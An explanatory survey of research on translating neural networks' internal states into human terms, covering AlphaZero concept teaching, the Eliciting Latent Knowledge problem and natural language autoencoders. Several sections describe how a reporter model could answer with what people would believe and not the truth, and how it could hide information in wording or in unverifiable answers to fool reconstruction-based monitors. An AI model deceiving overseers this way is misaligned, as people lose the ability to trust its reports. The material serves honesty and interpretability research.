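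Some of Gemma's synonyms were strange, such as "lack" for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An explanation containing one could be short and have the right effect on another model, but still mislead its human readers.

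### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* and tried to teach them without words.

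They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal states, chosen so that positions in the line of play AlphaZero preferred scored higher than positions in the lines it rejected. They then filtered the candidates:

- **Teachability:** an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the full version in the relevant positions, had to improve after training on examples. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
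- **Novelty:** the concept had to be easier to reconstruct from the internal states for AlphaZero's own games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Fewer than one in fifty candidate concepts survived. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and went on to new puzzles based on the same concepts, still without being told what the concepts were.

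| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) describes one of the unsuccessful cases. The grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black had a reply that seemed to hold on to extra material. AlphaZero's analysis gave more weight to space and to how badly the reply placed Black's rook. The researchers suspect this concept is hard and needs more examples.

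The experiment is encouraging but doesn't prove that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, and such a group might also have improved, just by learning to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players this experienced look for such moves anyway. They did make the comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

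If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, four solved puzzles were often enough to define each one. But the grandmasters already knew nearly all of the codebook, and a beginner would need years of chess first. The method also doesn't produce a written explanation. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board, but they warn that such labels oversimplify and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

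### Distinctions that may have no human concept

Vocabulary can't help if a network makes some distinctions that no person could learn. Most possible distinctions have no short definition, for the same reason that most strings have no short program. There are 2^10,000 ways to sort 10,000 internal states into two groups, but only about 2^2,240 sequences of 130 tokens to define them with. Inventing words doesn't solve this, because their definitions also count toward the length.

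Training, however, favours distinctions that help with prediction, and the world that the training text describes is full of regularities that people have noticed too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. They argue that reverse-engineering networks is intractable unless the conjecture is true, which is a good reason to hope for it but not evidence. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version that covers only most of the important behaviour.

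There are already some apparent exceptions. Hewitt and colleagues cite adversarial examples, where a change that looks meaningless to people, such as swapping one word in a prompt, completely alters a model's response. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. The AlphaZero results are evidence for the other side, but only for concepts that another network had already learned. The discarded candidates are hard to count as evidence for either side, since many may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

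A long definition is a much smaller problem than the lack of any pattern to define. Suppose a concept takes 10,000 words to explain and the alternative to naming it is a five-word workaround. A one-word name saves four words per use, so it makes up for the length of the explanation after 2,500 uses, and a network that processes millions of tokens could use a concept that often. But if a distinction is just a long list of unrelated cases, its definition is as long as the list. People could still name it and perhaps use the name to control the model, but they wouldn't understand what it meant, even with an honest report from the model.

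## Does the translator have to grow with the model?

Many of the questions people most want to ask a model can be asked in existing words. For example, to answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?", a translator only needs rules for finding that information in the model's internal state.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give the best-known argument that a translator may have to get longer as the model grows. They wanted to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world, even when people can't check the report. They considered rewarding short translators, on the theory that honest ones would be shorter. They concluded that this can fail, because an honest translator may get longer as the model grows while a dishonest substitute stays the same length.

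### The diamond in the vault

The example is a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. An AI system operates the devices. One part of the system, the predictor, is a network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system compares many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people rate best.

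Some sequences produce a video in which the diamond looks safe when it isn't. For example, a thief might take the diamond after putting a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in its place. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so something in its internal state must depend on the screen. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which the predictor uses but the video doesn't show.

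To get at it, they add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's state and answers questions. People train the reporter on scenes so simple that they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would get full marks:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
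- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the state. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

If a thief takes the diamond in full view, both reporters report that it is gone. If a screen hides the theft, the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. People can't correctly label scenes with a hidden theft, so the training data can't favor the direct translator over the human simulator. If people mislabel even a few scenes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

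Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and a rule for the probabilities at each arrow. Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the rest. No real network is this tidy, but the researchers wanted a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a method.

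### A penalty on length

The human simulator seems longer than the other reporter, the direct translator. It needs a full account of how people picture the world and draw conclusions from video, while the direct translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. A length penalty in the training objective should therefore select the direct translator.

The argument against this has four steps:

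1. The human simulator's length depends on the human model of the world, not on the size of the predictor.
2. The direct translator's length depends on how human concepts are built out of the predictor's variables. This can become more complicated as the predictor grows, with no obvious upper limit.
3. If the direct translator keeps getting longer, it eventually becomes longer than the human simulator.
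4. From then on, the penalty selects the human simulator.

Suppose the human simulator is 10 billion bits long and the direct translator is a thousandth as long as the predictor. The penalty selects the direct translator for predictors of up to 10 trillion bits, or 625 billion constants at 16 bits each, and the human simulator for larger ones. Training the reporter to answer only one question would shorten the direct translator and raise this threshold, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a large enough predictor would still exceed it.

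The argument depends mostly on its second step. The example given for this step is a predictor that works in terms of low-level physics and a person who asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor tracks solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If it tracks molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body. Atoms and fields would each add another layer of definitions.

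They add that this example isn't very realistic, and that nobody could extend it indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. In practice, they expect messier mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts. They also note that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated.

This is weak evidence that translators must grow with model size. In the physics example, the translator grows because the predictor's terms get further from human terms, and a larger model's terms need not be further away. A larger model might even have a variable for the number of people in the room, because that helps with prediction, and its translator would then be shorter. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may mostly use human concepts, but think these models could also become harder to understand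 as they surpass people.

The first step is also open to challenge. The human simulator predicts the beliefs of people who would have AI assistants to help them learn about the world. More computing power would allow better assistants as well as a larger predictor, so the human simulator would have to grow too. The reply is that there may be a limit to how complex an account of the world people can reach by doing science, even with help. Nobody has estimated that limit.

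### A penalty on computing time

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to do inference over the human model to answer even one question, while the direct translator might just look up the answer. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the direct translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer even a simple question.

The direct translator has an advantage, though, because it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Reuse can shorten the translator only by a fixed amount, at most the length of the human model. The computing time it saves has no such limit, because a human simulator that makes the best inferences it can will use more time whenever more is available.

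The saving only matters if the training questions require difficult inference. If they don't, the human simulator's running time stays roughly constant, and a large enough predictor again makes the direct translator slower than the human simulator. Making the questions harder doesn't necessarily help. For example, if the camera shows an encrypted message, the human simulator can't read it, and the direct translator can read it only if the predictor has decrypted it.

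The trainers would need a dataset of scenes where people are sure of the right answer and the predictor has computed it, but where a human simulator would need a lot of computation to infer it from the video. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a dataset, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for the computation the predictor used to produce the parts of its state that the reporter reads. If the predictor works through events in order, it reaches the theft before any later clues on the video, so the direct translator can stop sooner than a reporter that relies on those clues.

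A careful thief defeats this penalty by first rigging the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens. At that point, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

### Objects made of cells

An appendix to the report replaces the vault with the Game of Life, an imaginary world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead.

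In this version, people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they infer objects from how these counts change. One kind of object, which they call D, adds five to a block's count and moves diagonally. The predictor instead assigns probabilities to complete cell-by-cell histories of the grid, discards those that contradict the counts, and uses the rest to predict future counts.

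Suppose someone asks for the probability of a D at a certain place and time. The direct translator stores the pattern of cells that makes up a D, looks for it there in each remaining history, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator converts each history into counts, works out what people would infer from those counts, and reports that inference.

Christiano and colleagues then make the objects larger. If an object's pattern contains n cells, the costs grow as follows:

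| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Length | in proportion to n, to store the pattern | more slowly than n |
| Time | in proportion to n, to compare every cell | more slowly than n |

The human simulator's length grows slowly because "moves diagonally" describes an object of five million cells as well as one of five. Its running time grows slowly because people's observations are assumed, by Christiano and colleagues, to get coarser as the objects get larger. When n is large enough, the human simulator is both shorter and faster than the direct translator, so penalizing length or running time doesn't select the direct translator.

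These growth rates are assumptions. Storing a pattern takes about n bits only if the pattern has no shorter description. A million-cell object made of identical small parts would need far fewer bits.

The Game of Life has the same three rules whatever the size of its objects. As the objects get larger, the translator gets longer because each human concept covers more of the predictor's units, even though the predictor has no new rules to learn. A small model whose terms are far from human ones could need a longer translator than a large model whose terms are close to them.

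The example also limits another of their ideas, minimising the combined length of the predictor and the reporter. We can learn a lot about a predictor from its direct translator. For example, if we know that diamonds usually stay where they are, and the translator identifies the variable for the diamond's position, then that variable must usually stay constant. The translator could therefore shorten the description of the predictor and make up for some of its own length. We learn much less from a human simulator, since it works with any predictor that represents the video the same way. But when the predictor is just three rules, a million-bit translator can't make up for its length by shortening them.

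### Is there a limit?

In an online discussion of the report, Christiano suggested a limit on the translator's length. It applies if "knowledge" means only the information that the predictor actually uses to improve its predictions:

translator length ≤ length of the relevant part of the predictor + a term that depends only on the human model

He described this as a hope and didn't offer a proof. Even if it is true, the length penalty can still fail. In the example with made-up numbers, the translator was only a thousandth of the predictor's length and still became longer than the human simulator. But the limit would mean that an honest translator never has to be much longer than the model it translates, which affects whether building one is practical.

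A translator for the Game of Life doesn't have to store a million-cell pattern. Storing it would make the translator much longer than the game's three rules, which is why the game seems to break the limit. Given the rules and the human description of a D, a short program could instead try every possible pattern until it found one that behaved like a D. If only one pattern fits, this program stays short however large the pattern is. But it might have to try 2^1,000,000 patterns, so the limit could hold for Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, without holding for any translator that people could use.

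Christiano and colleagues suggest a more practical version of the same trick. The reporter would specify only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and training would find the part of the predictor's state that fits those facts. The main difficulty is that the human simulator fits them too, since the things people believe are diamonds are also rare, hard and sparkly.

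Forum commenters objected to the narrow definition of knowledge. Suppose the predictor represents the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls but never compares them. The translator then has to do an extra calculation to say whether the diamond is inside. This calculation is easy, but there is no limit to the questions people can ask, and some require arbitrarily long calculations. A translator that does whatever calculation is needed therefore has no maximum length, and forbidding extra calculation may make it useless.

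The replies also pointed out that once a screen covers the camera, the diamond's position no longer affects the video. Tracking the diamond wouldn't improve a predictor's predictions, so by the narrow definition the predictor wouldn't know where the diamond was, even if its state contained the answer. It would still know about the screen, and a translator that reported only the screen would give people enough reason to reject the plan.

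A compromise from the same discussion makes the cost of getting an answer part of the definition. A predictor has L-knowledge of a fact if a program of length K can read the fact off the record of the predictor's computation in time T, with:

K + log T < L

With logarithms to base 2, a 1,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a cost of 1,020. L then limits the length of the program that answers any one question. Like usable information, this limit leaves out anything that takes too much computing to extract. But somebody has to choose L, and nobody has shown that everything a predictor can use to make plans has a low cost.

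The translator's length is also limited if it only has to answer a fixed list of questions. Each question can be split into simpler ones until their answers can be read directly from the predictor's state. The total length of the rules for combining those answers is then an upper bound on the translator's length. A short list might be enough for guarding a diamond. But knowing that such a translator exists doesn't provide a way to find it or tell it apart from a human simulator.

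### Ideas from the prize contest

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the 2021 report, ran a contest for solutions in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000 each. A proposal that survived the counterexamples already on the list could win even if the organisers then found a new one, so winning didn't mean solving the problem.

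One winning idea was to compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. A separate network would keep just enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. Without the video, the reporter would have difficulty predicting what people would believe, so answering honestly might be its best option.

However, the compressor can run the human simulator itself, work out how a person would answer each question, and store those answers in the shortest possible code. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions take at most 20 bits, or fewer if some can be predicted from others. This code reveals nothing about the video beyond what the answers imply, but the answers are still what people would believe. The code can even be shorter than an honest compression, because it leaves out everything in the state that has no meaning to people.

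The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure this form of cheating is practical. The simplest version would have to go through every possible world. Some settings have approximations that need less computation, but assuming they are always available is pessimistic.

A more popular idea was to reward answers that are useful to another model. In the most common version, the second model tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers alone. The contest entry *elk contest submission route understanding through the human* has the second model predict the video instead. The human simulator's answers leave out what the predictor has computed that humans don't understand, so they should be less useful than honest ones. Natural language autoencoders later used the activation-guessing version as their training objective.

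The simple versions of this proposal fail because a reporter can hide information in its answers. By choosing between two wordings for each of 100 sentences, it can send 100 bits without changing what the sentences mean. It can also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose the true answer to each of 1,000 such questions is independently "no" 99 percent of the time. Honest answers then carry only about 81 bits, while a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often can carry 1,000. Rewarding the reporter for conveying more information could therefore favour false answers over true ones.

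Some entrants proposed removing differences in wording and checking that the answers were consistent with one another. But a reporter could still encode information in which consistent story it told. For example, it could describe events on the far side of the moon however it liked without contradicting anything on the video. The organisers could exclude questions about things that far from the vault, but if people can't tell whether somebody has tampered with the camera, the reporter can also hide information in its answer to that question. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that only this harder form of encoding could defeat, because such encoding may not always be feasible.

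Another winning proposal trains a series of predictors, each a little larger than the last, with a reporter for each. It penalises the length of the changes from one reporter to the next instead of keeping every reporter short. The first predictor may be simple enough for the direct translator to be the shortest reporter. After that, updating the direct translator should take a shorter change than replacing it with a human simulator.

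This works if the predictor's way of representing the world changes gradually. But a predictor might develop a second representation and at first give it only a little weight in its predictions. The direct translator would still need a complete set of rules for the new representation straight away. If those rules are longer than a human simulator, the smallest update is to use a human simulator for the new part. The reporter would then describe only part of the state faithfully.

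### The problem in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that correct feedback on a model's answers can't guarantee honesty. They assume an evaluator who never makes a mistake during training but would make one in some situation outside it. For example, an engineer might correctly judge every program in the training set but miss a subtle fault in a harder one. A model that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts the engineer's verdict then get the same score in training. If the training method doesn't distinguish between equally capable models, it may produce either. If the evaluator also makes predictable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest.

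Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their theorem doesn't depend on translation being long. Even with nothing to translate, feedback alone can't guarantee an honest model. Penalties on length or time distinguish between models that behave identically in training, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, but the 2021 counterexamples still apply to them.

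Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, described the evaluator to the model. In one experiment, they trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and a label in the prompt indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They trained the model on labels from 50 to 150 percent, then tested it with a label of 0 percent. It accepted 22 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 48 percent for a model trained without labels. But three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

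Several contest entries had similarly proposed training a model on labelled judgments from better and better evaluators, then asking it for a perfect evaluator's judgment. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn how the labelled judgments were produced, and behave badly when given a label that no real evaluator could have. The addition experiment doesn't settle this, because the model could do the sums itself and 0 percent isn't far outside the training range.

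There is also evidence that some direct translators are very short. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" language models, in which linear probes recovered correct answers from internal states even when the models' outputs were wrong. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A probe for Qwen2.5-7B would have 3,584 weights, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is roughly one two-millionth the length of the model's own constants. Doubling the width of the state would double the probe's length, but adding layers wouldn't change it.

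*Split Personality Training* also cites findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. This may be because a model already has the codebook for its own internal states, so its translator needs fewer new rules. But some states may have no translation into words. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that people can question about hidden causes, and acknowledges that parts of the predictor's internal state could contain beliefs that its statements can't express.

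The probe results are encouraging for questions whose answers have a simple form in the internal state, but Christiano and colleagues worried about human concepts that are very complicated functions of the state. The worst case is a translation more complex than the predictor itself, because the reporter could easily create the structure that researchers were looking for. Even a short probe with 3,584 weights can usually match any set of yes-or-no answers to 3,584 states, including random ones, so researchers need to test it on states they didn't use to fit it. When people can't check the answers for the states they care about most, a probe that reads the model's prediction of what people will believe can pass the same tests as one that reads the truth.

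## An experiment: forcing internal states through English text

A linear probe tests for one property of an internal state. Natural language autoencoders are trained to put most of the state into words at once, using the activation-guessing idea from the prize contest. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic reported training them on three Claude models. They also released versions for four open models. These experiments come close to measuring message length directly, but they also show that a text can score well even if most of its claims are false.

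### From numbers to English and back

The method uses three copies of a language model. The first stays fixed and supplies the internal states. The second, the verbaliser, turns a state into text, and the third, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a state. One round of training goes like this:

1. The fixed model processes a passage, and the researchers copy its internal state h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scale h to length 1.
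2. The verbaliser gets a standard prompt asking for a description of a vector, with h inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a text z of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor gets z and nothing else. It has the model's layers only up to the one that h came from, plus a final linear step that outputs a guess at h.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between the guess and h, and adjusts both networks to make it smaller.

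Writing AR(z) for the reconstructor's guess, the loss is:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Since h and the guess both have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. L is also the reconstruction error in the FVE formula.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true state as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement instead, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts to reduce the error. For the open models, it writes several texts for the same state, and training makes the texts that lead to smaller errors more likely.

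The loss doesn't require the text to be English. In some early runs, the texts turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict the next word. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the states from the summaries. Claude saw the passages but not the states, so its summaries were guesses about what the model was representing.

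After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start wording, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, this training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

Memorisation doesn't explain much of this. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports an FVE of 0.712 for the published autoencoders on text kept out of training, not far below the 0.752 on Qwen's model card.

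The texts for the Claude models have fewer than 500 tokens, and those for the open models have at most 150. The open models range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same FVE for all their autoencoders, 0.75 to 0.80. A model ten times as large therefore reached a similar score without longer texts, which is good evidence that message length needn't grow in proportion to model size, at least at this accuracy. But the unexplained fifth or quarter of the variance could contain more of interest in a larger model.

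The Claude results are harder to compare because the researchers chose the training settings separately for each model. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout than the autoencoders for the two smaller Haiku models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its texts revealed known facts.

### A translator as large as the model

The translator is much longer than the messages. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model it describes, so the one for Qwen2.5-7B has about seven billion constants, or 112 billion bits, and the one for Llama-3.3-70B is ten times as long. Translator length grows in proportion to model size only because the researchers chose to use a full copy. They weren't looking for the shortest translator that would work.

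The extra length is much smaller for someone who already has the model, because in principle they could rerun the translator's training from the program, the random seeds and the training text. The warm start for Qwen uses about 500,000 summaries. If each has 130 tokens, at 3.7 bits per token, they come to about 240 million bits, or roughly a five-hundredth of the model's length. The passages that Claude summarised would add to this. The combined length of the program, seeds and text is an upper bound on the translator's Kolmogorov complexity given the model, which ignores the computing time needed to rerun the training.

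A single translator can also work for more than one model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders, without retraining, to lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were built for. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

A person can read the chess manual and check that it decodes positions correctly, but can't learn why a state led to a particular sentence by reading the verbaliser's seven billion constants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbaliser could make its own inferences from a state and describe something the original model never computed.

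### Does the text mean what it says?

Like the reporters in the prize contest, the two networks could hide information in their choice of wording. To look for such a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations, gave the new versions to the reconstructor and measured the change in FVE:

- **Same meaning:** shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The loss didn't grow as training went on.
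- **Less content:** cutting the text to two or three sentences, or removing claims that contradicted each other, lowered the FVE substantially.

The small losses are evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. The large losses don't show that a code exists, because both of those rewrites delete information. But those losses suggest that even contradictory claims can help the reconstructor.

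In another test, researchers edited an explanation to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting states to the model's own state. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

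Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A prompt asked Claude for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the explanation probably captured something the model used to choose its answer.

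These tests don't rule out every private convention, and Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can. Suppose we swap "safe" and "dangerous" in everything the verbaliser writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before processing the text. The reconstructor then processes the same text as before, so the FVE stays the same, but a person who reads the swapped text will always be wrong about safety. The same argument works for any one-to-one relabelling of texts.

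A swap like this is unlikely after a warm start in ordinary English. Denamganaï looked for private conventions by having the reconstructor from one model family process explanations from another. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor was no worse than Qwen's own at picking out true descriptions of a conversation. For Gemma-3-12B, the model's own reconstructor did better on some tests, so Gemma's explanations had developed some conventions that the outside reconstructor couldn't use.

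### Right theme, wrong details

An explanation can be false even if its words have their ordinary meanings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that doesn't contain it. Researchers call such invented details confabulations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each one against the original passage. About 64 percent of claims about the passage's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about other details. The false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, for a passage about a dynasty, the explanation might name one of its kings whom the passage never mentioned.

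They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The data are noisy, so reconstruction error doesn't reliably identify the true claims in a given explanation. Repetition is a better sign, since claims that also appear in the explanations for nearby tokens are more likely to be true.

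The open models do worse. Lek and colleagues found that the passage contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the four published autoencoders' explanations. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave it first as Kristopher Ellis, then gave the last name as "Scott Gellell" and the full name as Tracy Ellzell. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look like garbled versions of "Grizzell", which might have helped the reconstructor.

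The same explanations were still informative. When Lek and colleagues gave another model only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the passage, it picked the right continuation at least 96 percent of the time.

Knowing the theme is enough for that test, but not for telling a true account from one that is nearly true. For 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, Denamganaï had a model write one true description and eight false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A judge model then had to pick out the true description. On the scoring scale, 0 percent means no better than with an explanation of some other conversation, and 100 percent means perfect:

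| What the judge saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The explanation (Qwen) | 12% |
| The explanation (Gemma) | about 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |

When the false descriptions instead came from other conversations, the scores for Qwen were between 58 and 74 percent, depending on the method. The explanations therefore identify the conversation quite well but give little reliable information about its details.

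Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the share of false claims to fall with more training, because true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, but it stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and unclear writing both became more common as the FVE rose.

Rewarding true claims directly works better. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This improved accuracy substantially, with little harm to most other results. But when the reward was used throughout a long training run, the verbaliser learned to be vague.

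### Training that starts from false descriptions

If reconstruction forced explanations to be true, training should correct a verbaliser that began with false ones. A replication on Qwen2.5-7B, which Denamganaï cites, tested this with Anthropic's published code. The researchers told Claude to identify the features a model would use, then write something related but false instead of stating them. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

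They trained one autoencoder from these false descriptions and another from normal ones. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 check the claims against 1,000 new passages. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the passage, because nobody could check whether it was true of the model's computation.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
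| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Training made the false explanations slightly more plausible and the normal ones much less plausible. The two autoencoders ended with nearly the same FVE, although one's explanations contained about ten times as many plausible claims as the other's.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. One is that a few true words may be enough. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word matters a great deal for the state at that point. *Some observations about NLA explanations* tested this on Gemma-3-12B, whose explanations usually have three paragraphs, one on the kind of document, one on the surrounding text and one on the final token. Removing the first two paragraphs hardly affected reconstruction, while removing the last one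 greatly increased the error. In the replication, an autoencoder trained only on the last paragraphs of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

The other possible reason is that the false claims carry information. They depended on the passage Claude was given, so a reconstructor could learn which false claims go with which passages. If Claude tends to write about Portuguese fishing villages when the passage is about Latin American crafts, a mention of those villages is a clue to the passage's topic.

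Training does remove falsehoods that carry no information. In another run, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to write this sentence, then dropped it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every state, so it used some of the 150 tokens without helping the reconstructor.

The replication used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training run. Even its normal autoencoder made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the results may not carry over to larger models. The Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE, about 0.61, despite making more plausible claims, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor indicator of whether claims are true.

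### What the score rewards

Suppose a passage is about Haydn and the verbaliser can't identify the composer. The state for a passage about Mozart is probably closer to the right one than the average state is. Writing "Mozart" therefore reduces the error, even though it is false, and gets a higher reward than naming nobody. A more honest text, such as "an 18th-century composer, perhaps Mozart", might do just as well, but the reward doesn't favour it.

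The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states, which point up, down, left and right and have length 1. If an explanation says only that the state is horizontal, it rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, so no single guess does well on both:

- **No explanation:** the best guess has an average squared error of 2.
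- **"Horizontal":** the error is still 2.
- **"Right":** the error is 0.

The word "horizontal" supplies one bit of true information but doesn't increase the reward. In general, when states and guesses have length 1, the smallest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the states that fit the explanation. Information that leaves this average unchanged doesn't affect the reward. Lek and colleagues therefore built a version in which the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the state and uses the explanation to remove the noise. In the example, a noisy copy might leave "right" and "up" as the likely candidates, and "horizontal" would then identify the state as "right". On three models, this version kept most of the gains in usefulness, and false claims increased less during training.

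An important fact may also have little effect on the FVE. Suppose that whether the model thinks it is being tested accounts for a thousandth of the variance. Reporting it correctly then adds at most 0.001 to the FVE. An explanation with an FVE of 0.75 leaves out a quarter of the variance, as much as 250 facts of that size would account for. A high FVE therefore can't show that an explanation includes the fact an auditor needs.

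A high FVE is evidence that an explanation is faithful to the state as a list of numbers, but it doesn't show that each sentence is true or that the explanation matches the model's mechanism. Šekrst and Geld apply this point to explanations that describe the model as believing it is being tested. The researchers' tests would give the same results if the state encoded only that the prompt looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark.

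### Shorter texts

Many words in an explanation are unnecessary for reconstruction. In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, a researcher trained several autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, each for 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every token the verbaliser wrote.

| Penalty per token | Length compared with no penalty | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | +0.007 |
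| 0.002 | about 40% shorter | −0.015 |
| 0.03 | a few words, occasionally none | falls below the warm start |

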